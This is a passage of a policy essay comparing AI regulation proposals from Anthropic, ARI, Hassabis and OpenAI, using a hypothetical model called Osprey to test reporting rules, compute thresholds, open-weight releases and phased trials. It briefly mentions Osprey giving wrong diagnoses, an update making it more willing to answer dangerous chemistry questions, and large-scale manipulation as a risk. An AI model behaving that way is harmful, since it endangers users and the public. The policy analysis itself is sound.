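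The federal plans mostly avoid the problem by checking for a few severe hazards, as the 2024 Senate bill did, and leaving ordinary harms to others. Anthropic, for example, would leave Osprey's wrong diagnoses to state law and the courts, where a developer that had followed the federal rules could still be liable. That division seems reasonable, but the teenager using the counseling app would be no better protected than before. ARI's list is broader and includes large-scale manipulation, which is probably harder to test for than hacking.

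Anthropic also sensibly proposes that a developer publish a new report if a release is materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four risk areas, or has materially weaker safeguards. This rule could cover the monthly update that made Osprey more willing to answer dangerous chemistry questions, and it would exempt the harmless near-copy. It would not apply to the office customer who connected Osprey to live computer networks, because that customer isn't a covered developer. Resident examiners would probably miss the connection too, since they would work at the developer's offices.

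### Rivals that catch up

A plan that lets developers release models without waiting gives unregulated rivals no extra time to catch up. Under Anthropic's bill, Osprey would reach the public as soon as its developer was ready. But hospitals and browser makers would lose the months of early access that phases could give them, and the government would have to rely on recalls, which don't work for open-weight models. The test results for an open-weight model would appear on the same day as its weights. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap in regulation. Hassabis would let the same framework cover open and closed models.

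Hassabis's plan defines frontier models by benchmark scores, which is better than using a computation threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with too little computation to reach Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, let alone ARI's 10²⁶. Yet Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on benchmarks. But identifying a foreign model doesn't let an American body stop people from downloading it.

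The nuclear comparison is weakest on this point, because a country that wants a bomb has to obtain rare material and large facilities, whereas anyone can copy a file. The examiners in the November outline would check that developers protected their models from theft, but the outline doesn't mention open-weight or foreign models.

Anthropic's framework is the only one of these plans that discusses at length what happens after a dangerous ability spreads. Its second part recommends disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which would help "wherever the capability originates". It would also have developers report to the agency and to one another when someone tries to copy a model using its answers. The framework acknowledges that the most important defenses take years to build, and rivals may need only a few months.

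### What they give up without phases

Semafor points out that flying became safe only after decades of new rules and better technology, and that safety tests depend on what people have learned from past mistakes. Phases would let a regulator learn from smaller mistakes. None of the designs in the table requires a limited release with prior agreement on which outcomes to measure.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that, in November, OpenAI proposed another kind of phase, in which developers would show their safeguards work before moving past agreed levels of ability. The first level would focus on whether people can monitor what a system does. Because these checks would come before developers built a more capable model, they could address harm during testing, which a trial with users can't. But it's unclear who would verify the developers' claims.

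Hassabis's plan would be the easiest to combine with a drug-style phase. After its 30-day review, the standards body could let 10,000 people use Osprey for another 30 days. Osprey would then reach the public on day 60, a month before even the fastest rival in the earlier timeline. If none of the 10,000 had a serious accident, the body could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar users would have one over the same period. The review's laboratory tests for hacking and biology wouldn't provide that information.
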